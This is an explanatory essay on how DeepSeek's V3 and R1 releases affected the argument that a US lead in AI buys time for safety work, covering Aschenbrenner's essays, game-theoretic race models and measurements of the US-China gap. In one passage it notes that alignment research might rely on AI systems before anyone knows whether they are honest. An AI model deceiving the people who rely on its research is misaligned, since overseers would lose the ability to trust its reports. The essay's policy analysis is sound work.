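# How DeepSeek's early 2025 releases affected arguments for a US AI lead as a safety margin

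## What DeepSeek released and why it alarmed Washington

DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, released the language models DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 solved mathematics and programming problems about as well as OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest American models, at a small fraction of the price. Within a week of R1's release, American technology shares had fallen sharply and politicians in Washington were asking whether the United States was still ahead of China in AI.

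DeepSeek's releases also mattered to people who worried less about national standing than about the risks of advanced AI. Some writers on those risks had argued that a comfortable American lead would make the technology safer, because the leader could slow down at a dangerous moment and still finish first. They measured a lead by the number of months a follower would need to match what the leader can do now. DeepSeek had come close enough to the frontier, the set of the most capable models at a given time, that these writers had to re-estimate the American lead.

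### A hedge fund's laboratory

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades on machine-learning predictions. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund in 2015 and started DeepSeek in 2023. The fund provided money, chips, and engineers with long experience in making hardware run faster. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors, then the world's most advanced AI chips, according to press reports cited in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Only four other Chinese companies had as many, all of them large technology firms. Charles Mok writes in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that Liang hired mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities. Liang's stated aim was artificial general intelligence, a machine that can learn any task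 a person can.

V3 was DeepSeek's third-generation language model. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts until the model is good at predicting the next piece of a text. This first stage, pretraining, used 14.8 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words) and took more than 95 per cent of the chip time that went into V3. DeepSeek then used example answers and some reinforcement learning to turn the model into a useful assistant. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which keeps it cheap to run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its performance level with that of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also gives a cost of about $5.6 million for the training run. That figure excludes all earlier research, but many newspapers later repeated it without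 saying so.

Specialists noticed V3 at once. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who pointed out that Meta had used about eleven times as much chip time on a model that looked weaker. Karpathy said V3 would be highly impressive if it held up in wider testing. Few people outside the field paid attention until R1 appeared.

### How R1 differs from V3

R1 is a reasoning model, which means its developers used reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI showed the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but kept the training method to itself. DeepSeek published its own method, which turned out to be fairly simple, in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

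The researchers started from the pretrained version of V3 and gave it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with a single numerical solution or programming tasks with a set of tests. The model wrote sixteen attempts at each problem. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and for the right format, but did not score the quality of the reasoning in between. The training algorithm then compared the attempts by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, if four of the sixteen attempts are right, and the format reward is left aside, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make text like the right attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely.

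Repeating this over 10,400 steps raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how to check its work. This first version, R1-Zero, gave answers that were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, Guo and colleagues therefore added several thousand examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training, which improved the model's general usefulness considerably but its mathematics only slightly.

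DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1". Dean Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, a commentary for the website Lawfare, agreed that R1 matched o1 or came close on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and competitive programming. These are mostly tasks with answers a machine can check, which is the kind of task R1's training rewarded. R1 was weaker elsewhere. Its developers reported that it could not use tools such as search engines and was not much better than V3 at software engineering. OpenAI had also already announced a stronger successor to o1, so R1 had caught up with a leading American product in some subjects but not with the frontier.

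It is harder to dismiss how easy the method was. OpenAI's advance had rested on an idea, and a capable team elsewhere found much the same one within months. Ball concluded that a government can limit a rival's supply of chips, but that "discovery can be neither export controlled nor monopolized".

### Open weights and distillation

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with open weights, which means it published the model's trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. The licence allowed commercial use with almost no conditions. Meta was then the only American company publishing its best models this way; OpenAI and Anthropic let customers send questions to their models but kept the weights private. American firms, including Microsoft and the search company Perplexity, soon offered R1 from their own servers. Open weights matter to any argument about leads because publication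 can't be undone and reaches everyone at once. Once R1 was out, a developer in any country could start from its level without repeating DeepSeek's work.

The licence also permitted distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, often stronger, model. A small model trained on a large model's answers usually performs better than one trained on the original data alone, and distillation costs far less than building the large model did. DeepSeek used it to make six smaller versions of R1, some of which run on a good laptop.

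Many Americans suspected that DeepSeek had also distilled OpenAI's models into its own. Ball thought this very likely because V3 often described itself as a model made by OpenAI. Guo and colleagues said instead that V3's pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that DeepSeek had unintentionally included some pages containing text written by OpenAI's models. Under either explanation, V3 was trained on some output from OpenAI's models, so its descriptions of itself cannot settle which is true.

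### What Americans had assumed

AI developers need computing power, or compute, to train and run their models, and they get it mainly from advanced chips. The best chips come from Nvidia, an American company. Since October 2022, the US government has limited Chinese developers' access to compute through export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. The original rules barred chips that exceeded set thresholds for both processing power and the speed at which chips pass data to one another. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its leading H100 chip with slower connections, and sold it legally in China until Washington tightened the thresholds in October 2023. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s.

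Before January 2025, Americans usually assumed that the several companies at the frontier were all American, that no Chinese company was close, and that chip controls were keeping it that way. When OpenAI showed o1, Ball recalls, many observers thought its method was years ahead of anything abroad, and after more than two years of controls some expected Chinese companies to be far behind. In *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, the columnist Fareed Zakaria described a national assumption that money, chips and inventiveness would keep the United States well ahead, and called it hubris.

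These descriptions all date from after the shock, and people who have just been surprised tend to exaggerate how certain everyone was beforehand. Researchers had respected DeepSeek's papers for at least a year. CSIS analysts go further and argue that the low cost should have surprised nobody, because the compute needed for a given level of performance had been falling steeply for years. They argue that somebody was bound to produce a model like V3 around that time, but that nobody had expected it to come from a Chinese laboratory with a staff trained almost entirely in China.

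### The last week of January 2025

The public discovered DeepSeek through its free chatbot app, which by Monday 27 January had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store and led the rankings in 51 other countries. Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17 per cent that day, cutting the company's value by $593 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company in Wall Street history, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The Nasdaq index lost 3.1 per cent, and an index of semiconductor companies had its worst day since March 2020.

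Investors mainly feared that demand for chips would fall. If a good model could be trained and run cheaply, the data centres that American companies were planning might prove far too large. President Trump had announced a $500 billion private plan to build them the week before. By the next morning, Andrew Nusca's *DeepSeek* (2025), in Fortune, carried a colleague's opposing argument that cheaper AI would find more uses and so raise demand for chips. Nvidia won back about 9 per cent that day and most of the rest within weeks. The crash is therefore poor evidence about the American lead, because it reflected expectations about chip sales that investors soon revised.

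DeepSeek's release of R1 got the attention of politicians. On the Monday a week later, Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, spoke of "today's announcement from China". He told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Schumer, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had spread the phrase in a post, which Steidler quotes in *China's DeepSeek AI Coup*. It refers to the first satellite in orbit, launched by the Soviet Union in 1957, which many Americans took as proof that their country was falling behind. In a longer speech, Schumer said that China was catching up, and that a country that fell behind in AI would fall behind "everywhere: economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally" (*Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*).

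President Trump (2025) was calmer in his *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida*. On the Monday evening, he called the release "a wake-up call for our industries" but also a positive development, since American companies could now get the same results for less money. In the same passage he mentioned revoking his predecessor's AI regulations and promised that American technology companies would "dominate the future". Mok found the political response subdued compared with the stock market's, which was true of the president.

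Some commentators dismissed DeepSeek's results as propaganda, but American university researchers refuted that charge in their first attempts to reproduce parts of the work. Others accepted the results but thought the panic was excessive. In *DeepSeek*, Froman (2025), president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, collected the views of its fellows. They disagreed about whether the episode discredited the export controls or showed the need to enforce them better. One fellow, Michael Horowitz, observed that DeepSeek had built on other developers' models, so being first might bring only a small advantage for this generation of AI. He added that controls generally just buy time, which a country can use to extend its lead through investment.

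Schumer, Trump and Horowitz all wanted the United States to stay ahead for the sake of wealth, military strength and influence over a rival. The comparison with Sputnik also favored speed, since the United States had responded to the satellite by racing to the moon and had won. People who had counted on a lead for safety wanted the leader to be able to give up some months of it for testing and for research into keeping powerful systems under control. A country that speeds up whenever the gap seems to narrow would not use its lead that way. DeepSeek had matched much of what o1 could do about four months after OpenAI first showed it, using chips that Washington had meant to be second-rate, and had then given the result away. This raised the question of whether the United States still had any time to spare for safety and, if it did not, whether any policy could win that time back.

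## The argument that a lead buys time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, seven months before DeepSeek released R1. He had spent the previous year at OpenAI working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. He predicted that AI systems would soon take over AI research, speeding up progress so much that AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in less than a year. Writers on AI risk call that period the takeoff.

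Aschenbrenner thinks people can solve alignment but fears that a fast takeoff would leave them too little time. Developers steered 2024 models largely by having people rate answers and training the models to give more of what the raters liked. In the chapter *Superalignment*, he argues that this will stop working once people can no longer judge the answers, for example when a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has just invented. In a fast takeoff, the method would fail just as the systems became powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers might have to stop for months to find a better method, which would be hard to do with a rival close behind.

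A long lead would remove the difficulty. Aschenbrenner writes that it would let the United States and its allies "cash in" part of their advantage, for example by delaying six months in the middle of the takeoff to make sure of safety. Short of a full stop, he also suggests moving a large share of a developer's computing power from making models stronger to making them safe. In a footnote to *Lock Down the Labs*, the chapter on security, he adds that the time could also be used to build defences against newly invented weapons and to let human decision-makers think.

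Aschenbrenner contrasts a lead of two years with a lead of two months. If the leader pauses for six months and the follower keeps its old pace, a two-year lead shrinks to 18 months, while a two-month lead leaves the leader four months behind. Aschenbrenner doubts that a country with a two-month lead would pause at all. He expects it to race through the takeoff at full speed, out of fear that the other side is doing the same.

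### Five premises

The conclusion that the United States should seek a long lead for the sake of safety depends on five claims, which Aschenbrenner makes in different places:

1. The leader is far enough ahead to afford the delay.
2. The follower will not close the gap while the leader slows down.
3. The leader will choose to slow down.
4. The time gained will lower the risk.
5. No agreement between the rivals could do the same job more cheaply.

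If any of the first four is false, a lead does little for safety. If only the fifth is false, a lead would work, but there is a better way to get the time.

Aschenbrenner thought American companies were well ahead in methods and would stay ahead if they kept their secrets, but that they were keeping them very badly. He argued that a spy who copied the weights of a model capable of AI research would give China the means to start its own takeoff. "Any lead the US had would vanish," he writes. Much of *Lock Down the Labs* is a plea for security strict enough to prevent this. He worried less about a Chinese team finding the same methods independently, although he expected China to compete seriously once its government understood what was at stake.

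The leader might also be unwilling to slow down. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in *Superalignment* that no AI company had shown much willingness to accept costly trade-offs for safety. Part of the problem is that the argument is about countries, but companies decide whether to slow down. Aschenbrenner notes that security measures that slow every American company by 10 per cent might be good for the United States but bad for any one company that adopted them alone. A pause raises the same problem, because a two-year lead over China does not protect an American company from an American competitor two months behind it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, so at least one leader now says he has the willingness that Aschenbrenner found missing.

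Proponents of a lead offer the least argument for the claim that extra time lowers risk, perhaps because it seems obvious. Aschenbrenner believes it because he thinks researchers have several promising lines of work and would soon have millions of automated assistants. He acknowledges that people would then be relying on AI systems for alignment research before they knew whether those systems were honest. If six months of work ended in false confidence, the result could be worse than no delay.

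He thought a safety treaty was fanciful as long as the race was close, and he expected China to accept a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win.

### A formal version

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a precise model of the link between lead and safety in a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released it as a report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

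Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI. The AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus a number that Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with enmity 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with enmity 1 considers it no better than a disaster.

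Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's capability advantage, e the enmity between the teams and s the leader's safety level. The follower can win only by cutting precautions enough to make up for Δ, which means a safety level just below s − Δ. It values its own success at 1, so winning this way is worth about s − Δ. If the leader wins instead, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower then gets 1 − e, so losing is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore gains nothing by undercutting the leader as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

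| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

Below the cap, halving enmity improves safety exactly as much as doubling the lead. A government that cares about safety can therefore also try to reduce enmity, even if it isn't ahead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, and merging rival projects. But friendlier relations can't fully replace a lead. At a lead of 0.1, enmity has to fall to 0.1 before the leader takes every precaution, and at a lead of zero, the leader takes none unless enmity is also zero.

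One unit of lead in the table is the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution, rather than a fixed number of months. If dropping them all saved a year, to take an illustrative figure, Aschenbrenner's two-month lead would be about 0.17, which at enmity 1 means an 83 per cent chance of disaster. His two-year lead would be 2, twice what complete safety requires. If dropping them saved only two months, a two-month lead would be enough for complete safety. The value of a lead therefore depends on how much a rival can gain by dropping precautions, which nobody has measured for advanced AI.

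The model also reduces the race to a single decision. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that this leaves out how rivals watch and respond to each other over time. The two economists partly fill this gap in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm moves beyond what safety research can handle. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think the results might apply to the United States and China.

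One equilibrium in their model closely resembles using up a lead for safety. The follower races, while the leader goes a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. For example, if the leader is six months of full-speed work beyond the safe level and safety research moves at half that speed, the leader has to wait twelve months. A leader that started with a 24-month lead would still be twelve months ahead after the pause. If the lead were only two months, the follower would catch up after two months, while the leader was still five months of full-speed work beyond the safe level.

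Aschenbrenner expects all restraint to end at that point. But in Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, two firms that are level both pause, provided they are not too far beyond what is safe, because a disaster would end the profits of both. This works only if the danger is high enough relative to the profits from pressing on. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of this kind, and at intermediate levels the firms may either race or pause. A close race is therefore less hopeless than Aschenbrenner suggests, at least between rivals who see the danger clearly and agree on how large it is.

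### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with enmity 1 and capabilities drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 2, their formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The chance rises to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 per cent if each knows both.

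A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, a strong team also takes risks if its rival is close, and close races are more common than races in which both teams are weak. Private knowledge is therefore usually safer than public knowledge, but public knowledge can be safer when enmity is low and precautions greatly affect speed.

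This result assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption. In its model, a higher score only raises a state's chance of winning, and how much depends on a parameter called decisiveness. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model returns to the rule that the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. When decisiveness is low enough, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, because states that discover a wide gap compete less and states that discover a narrow one gain less by cutting corners. In the paper's main example, public knowledge is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above 6, the level at which a state with a 0.1 advantage in score wins about 65 per cent of the time.

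Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the dangerous case with Sputnik. Before the Soviet launch in 1957, the US government underestimated its rival and put little weight on speed in its own satellite programme, but afterwards it hurried. R1's release was similar news about a rival's capability. Their model implies that such news can cause a leader to cut precautions in a race where a small advantage decides the winner, even if the gap has not changed.

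Secrecy can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had four, but it still built more than a thousand by 1965.

A longer lead may not always be safer either. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a model by Stafford and others, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. This is likely because of how the follower behaves. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, finds that a follower facing a moderately hostile rival holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up. A follower that dreads losing has less reason to wait. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence from human players,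 who were more inclined to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. A laboratory game is very different from a contest between governments, but the finding is a problem for the argument, in which usually only the leader's caution matters. A pause by the leader doesn't protect anyone from a catastrophe that the follower can cause while still behind.

### A lead for safety and a lead for power

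Aschenbrenner gives more space to another reason for wanting the United States ahead. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than any human, to bring military dominance. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a very fast takeoff. He argues that the democracies must win because the Chinese Communist Party, if it developed superintelligence first, could dominate other countries and make its rule at home permanent.

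This argument is about power, and it would hold even if alignment were solved. The safety argument would hold even if China were a friendly democracy, as long as its developers were careless enough that the leader feared letting them get ahead. A leader concerned with power should keep and extend its lead, while one concerned with safety should be ready to give some of it up.

A country with a two-year lead can delay six months for safety work and still be 18 months ahead. With an eight-month lead, the same delay leaves two months, and anyone who believes that a few months can decide a war will resist it. Many policy documents nevertheless cite both safety and strategic advantage as reasons to seek a lead. In May 2026 Anthropic urged the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it called enormously advantageous, and added that such a lead would help efforts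 to discuss AI safety with Chinese experts. In January 2026 Amodei had also described a lead as a buffer that democracies could use to proceed more carefully.

The argument about power can also weaken the argument about safety. Someone who believes that a rival's victory means permanent subjection holds something close to enmity 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the level at which a given lead provides the least safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly concludes, without the mathematics, that when every party places enormous value on being first, the race takes time and resources away from safety research and makes cooperation on it much harder. Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that the fear is justified, but he would then have to accept that the United States needs a longer lead than it would against a rival it feared less.

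### How long a lead the argument needs

The lead required depends mainly on how fast the takeoff is and how hard alignment turns out to be. As a rough example, suppose that making the takeoff safe takes 18 months of research that nobody can do beforehand, because the systems to study don't exist yet. If the takeoff would last 12 months at full speed, the leader needs a six-month lead to finish the research, which matches Aschenbrenner's example. If it would last only three months, the leader needs a 15-month lead. If it would last three years, the leader can finish the research without slowing down.

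This calculation leaves out three factors that could change the answer. Automated researchers might do the 18 months of work in far less time. A fast takeoff also makes mistakes more serious, because a leader that slows down for four months longer than its lead allows could face a rival with a much more capable system. And as AI takes over research, the number of chips each side has may matter more than who is ahead on a given day. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues on these grounds that the United States, with about nine times China's AI computing power, has a large enough advantage to slow down.

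Alignment may also need much more than 18 months. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. He was replying to an essay by Amodei that seemed to him to imply that a slowdown within the United States might be enough. If Lifland is right, no lead the United States has or could plausibly win would be long enough, and an agreement with China would be nearly necessary.

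So the argument for a lead is strongest when alignment is moderately hard, because a leader has little need to slow down if alignment is easy, and neither a two-month nor a two-year lead is long enough if it takes a decade. Aschenbrenner's confidence that a long lead would be enough depends on a technical judgement about alignment, which people who share all his views about China can still reject.

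### Which premises DeepSeek's models could test

DeepSeek's models bear on whether the United States was far enough ahead. If the four months between o1 and R1 had been the whole American lead, a six-month delay would have exceeded it by two months. The models also bear on whether a follower would close the gap while the leader slowed, because DeepSeek had arrived at a similar training method, and no one has shown that it stole the method. The security that Aschenbrenner called for can prevent theft, but it does much less to stop a team that can work out the method for itself.

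The releases indirectly affect both the leader's willingness to slow down and the case for an agreement. Each month of delay uses up a larger share of a shorter lead, and a public scare about China makes delay harder for politicians to defend. If a lead can no longer provide the time for safety work, an agreement looks better by comparison, even if it is no easier to reach. However, a Chinese government that thinks it is catching up may see less reason to sign one.

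R1's results measure how well a model solves problems in mathematics and programming, not how well researchers would use six more months of alignment work. The model's release in January 2025 therefore gave no one a reason to change their mind about whether extra time would make a takeoff safer.

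## How far ahead the United States was, and how a lead is measured

Estimates of the American lead in January 2025 depend on which OpenAI model is compared with R1. R1 came out four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1, but only five weeks after the 17 December version of o1 that *DeepSeek-R1* uses for comparison. DeepSeek had not yet matched o3, the stronger successor that OpenAI had already announced.

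People in the debate also meant different things by "the gap." Some counted the months between an American release and a Chinese release with the same score. Others meant how far China was behind the models American companies had built but not released. Newspapers mostly compared what each side had spent on training, and people interested in chip controls compared each side's total computing power. The argument for a lead as a safety margin depends on the length of the lead in months, so differences in money and chips matter to it only as clues to how fast a follower can move.

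### What R1 matched

| Test | R1 | o1 (17 December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing code | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because the model is hard to use from mainland China. In competition mathematics, R1 equalled a version of o1 that was five weeks old. On short factual questions, R1 scored below the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in May 2024, which got 38.2 per cent, so by that measure DeepSeek was more than eight months behind. Any single figure for the lag is an average over tests like these and depends on which tests are chosen.

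Release dates can mislead too, because companies hold finished models back for different lengths of time. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the end of January 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic released the model in June 2024, roughly two to five months after training it. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024 and released it almost immediately. V3 was therefore released six months after Sonnet but trained seven to ten months after it.

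Chinese developers also have models that outsiders can't see. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning, so it had a working reasoning model by December 2024 at the latest. If a takeoff begins inside a company, the best unreleased model is the one that matters. Outsiders have measured almost only public releases, so their estimates of the lead could be too high or too low.

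### What V3 and R1 cost

DeepSeek calculated its $5.6 million training cost for V3 by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists the hours for each stage of V3's training. The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1*, published in Nature in 2025, lists them for the reasoning stage.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
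| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 in total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Reasoning stage in total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

R1 builds on V3. Training both cost about $5.9 million, and turning V3 into a reasoning model added only 5 per cent to V3's cost. These figures cover only the final runs, so the table leaves out DeepSeek's earlier trials of R1's training on a smaller model, which used older A100 chips. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics added that DeepSeek had not rented its chips.

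Within those limits the figure is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from V3's size and training data that training it took about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. The paper's dollar estimate, $2.9 million, is lower than DeepSeek's because it assumes cheaper computing. It concludes that V3's design still follows the known scaling laws, the regularities that link a model's size and training data to the computing power it needs.

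Much of the astonishment came from comparing $5.6 million, the cost of one training run, with the billions that American companies were spending overall. The difference between individual training runs is smaller but still impressive. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model that Karpathy had compared with V3, at 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips than V3 used. Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

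Comparing whole companies shrinks the difference further. According to press reports, DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100 and H800, at a cost of around $1 billion. Amodei could not confirm the number. If it is right, V3's final training run used 4 per cent of DeepSeek's chips, and the large American developers had perhaps two or three times as many chips in total.

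### Whether V3 was on trend

Like the CSIS analysts, Amodei thought the low cost of V3 should have surprised nobody, and he estimated how fast costs were falling. In 2020 his team had estimated that better algorithms alone cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance by a factor of 1.68 a year. In 2025 he guessed that the factor was about 4, including hardware and other efficiencies.

At that rate, a model as good as the American models of a year earlier should cost a quarter as much to train. V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, and reaching its level of performance took about half as much computing power. Training a model like V3 at the end of 2024 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as training the American models had.

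The trend predicted that V3 would cost one-eighth as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At $5.6 million, V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only 5.4 times cheaper, a smaller saving than predicted. Amodei did not disclose the exact figure but concluded that DeepSeek was on trend at best.

Amodei's conclusion depends on his guesses. At the 2020 rate of 1.68 a year, the expected saving is only a factor of 3.4, and V3 would have been well ahead of the trend. He also allowed a full year for costs to fall, although he dated V3 only seven to ten months after Sonnet. Over that shorter period, a rate of 4 a year gives an expected saving of between 4.5 and 6.3 times, which would still put V3 about on trend if Sonnet cost $30 million. So his argument still holds with the dates corrected, but not with a much slower rate of progress. He also had an interest in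 the answer, since he runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend chip controls.

He judged V3 to be "close to the performance of US models 7-10 months older". He was less impressed by R1. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning was so new, he wrote, that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and any company with a good pretrained model could do the same. He expected this to end once developers were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on that stage. DeepSeek later put its own spending on that stage for R1 at $294,000, which fits his account well. If he was right, R1 made the American lead look shorter than it was, and the gap should have widened again.

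*Anthropic CEO*, a post on the website Hugging Face replying to Amodei's essay, argued that Chinese open models had already caught up with closed American ones and might soon pass them. It also accused Amodei of mixing up two versions of Sonnet by giving the age of the original when the version that was clearly better at coding was a newer one. In DeepSeek's own tests, the October 2024 Sonnet solved 50.8 per cent of a set of real software problems and V3 solved 42 per cent. If Amodei meant that version, the comparison shows only that V3 was more than two months behind.

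A later calculation using a different method supports his estimate. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each leading open model to the earliest closed model with the same score on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests. V3 matches Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which is 9.8 months older. The reply on Hugging Face was right about mathematics and competitive programming, where R1 had caught up with o1, but it was wrong to generalise from them.

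### Measurements since R1

The US government began publishing its own test results in September 2025. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 standard benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost all of them and solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. One American model also did work of similar quality for 35 per cent less on average, so DeepSeek had lost its price advantage, at least for a time. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", but CAISI did not estimate the lag in months.

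The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Using this index, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to fourteen months, and that every model at the frontier had been American. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its findings, gives a lag of only three months for October 2025, but that figure compares open models with closed ones, regardless of where their developers are. Epoch AI put the lag of open models at four months for the period since January 2026.

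In May 2026, CAISI (2026) published its first estimate in months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used item response theory, a method from the design of school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

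V4 performed as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. On CAISI's scale, V4 scored 800 and the best American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of success, so V4 should solve about 7 per cent of the time a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. That same month, Anthropic, which wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months, described the existing lead as several months.

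The next Chinese model that CAISI assessed was less far behind. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI rated it level overall with an American model from six months earlier, in December 2025, and level on cybersecurity with one from four months earlier, in February 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a similar lag. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models that were four to seven months older, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

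Kimi K3 then revived the claim that China had caught up. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that K3 beat both American models in front-end coding tests by Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers. Shen cited analysts in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) who thought the gap might shrink to weeks.

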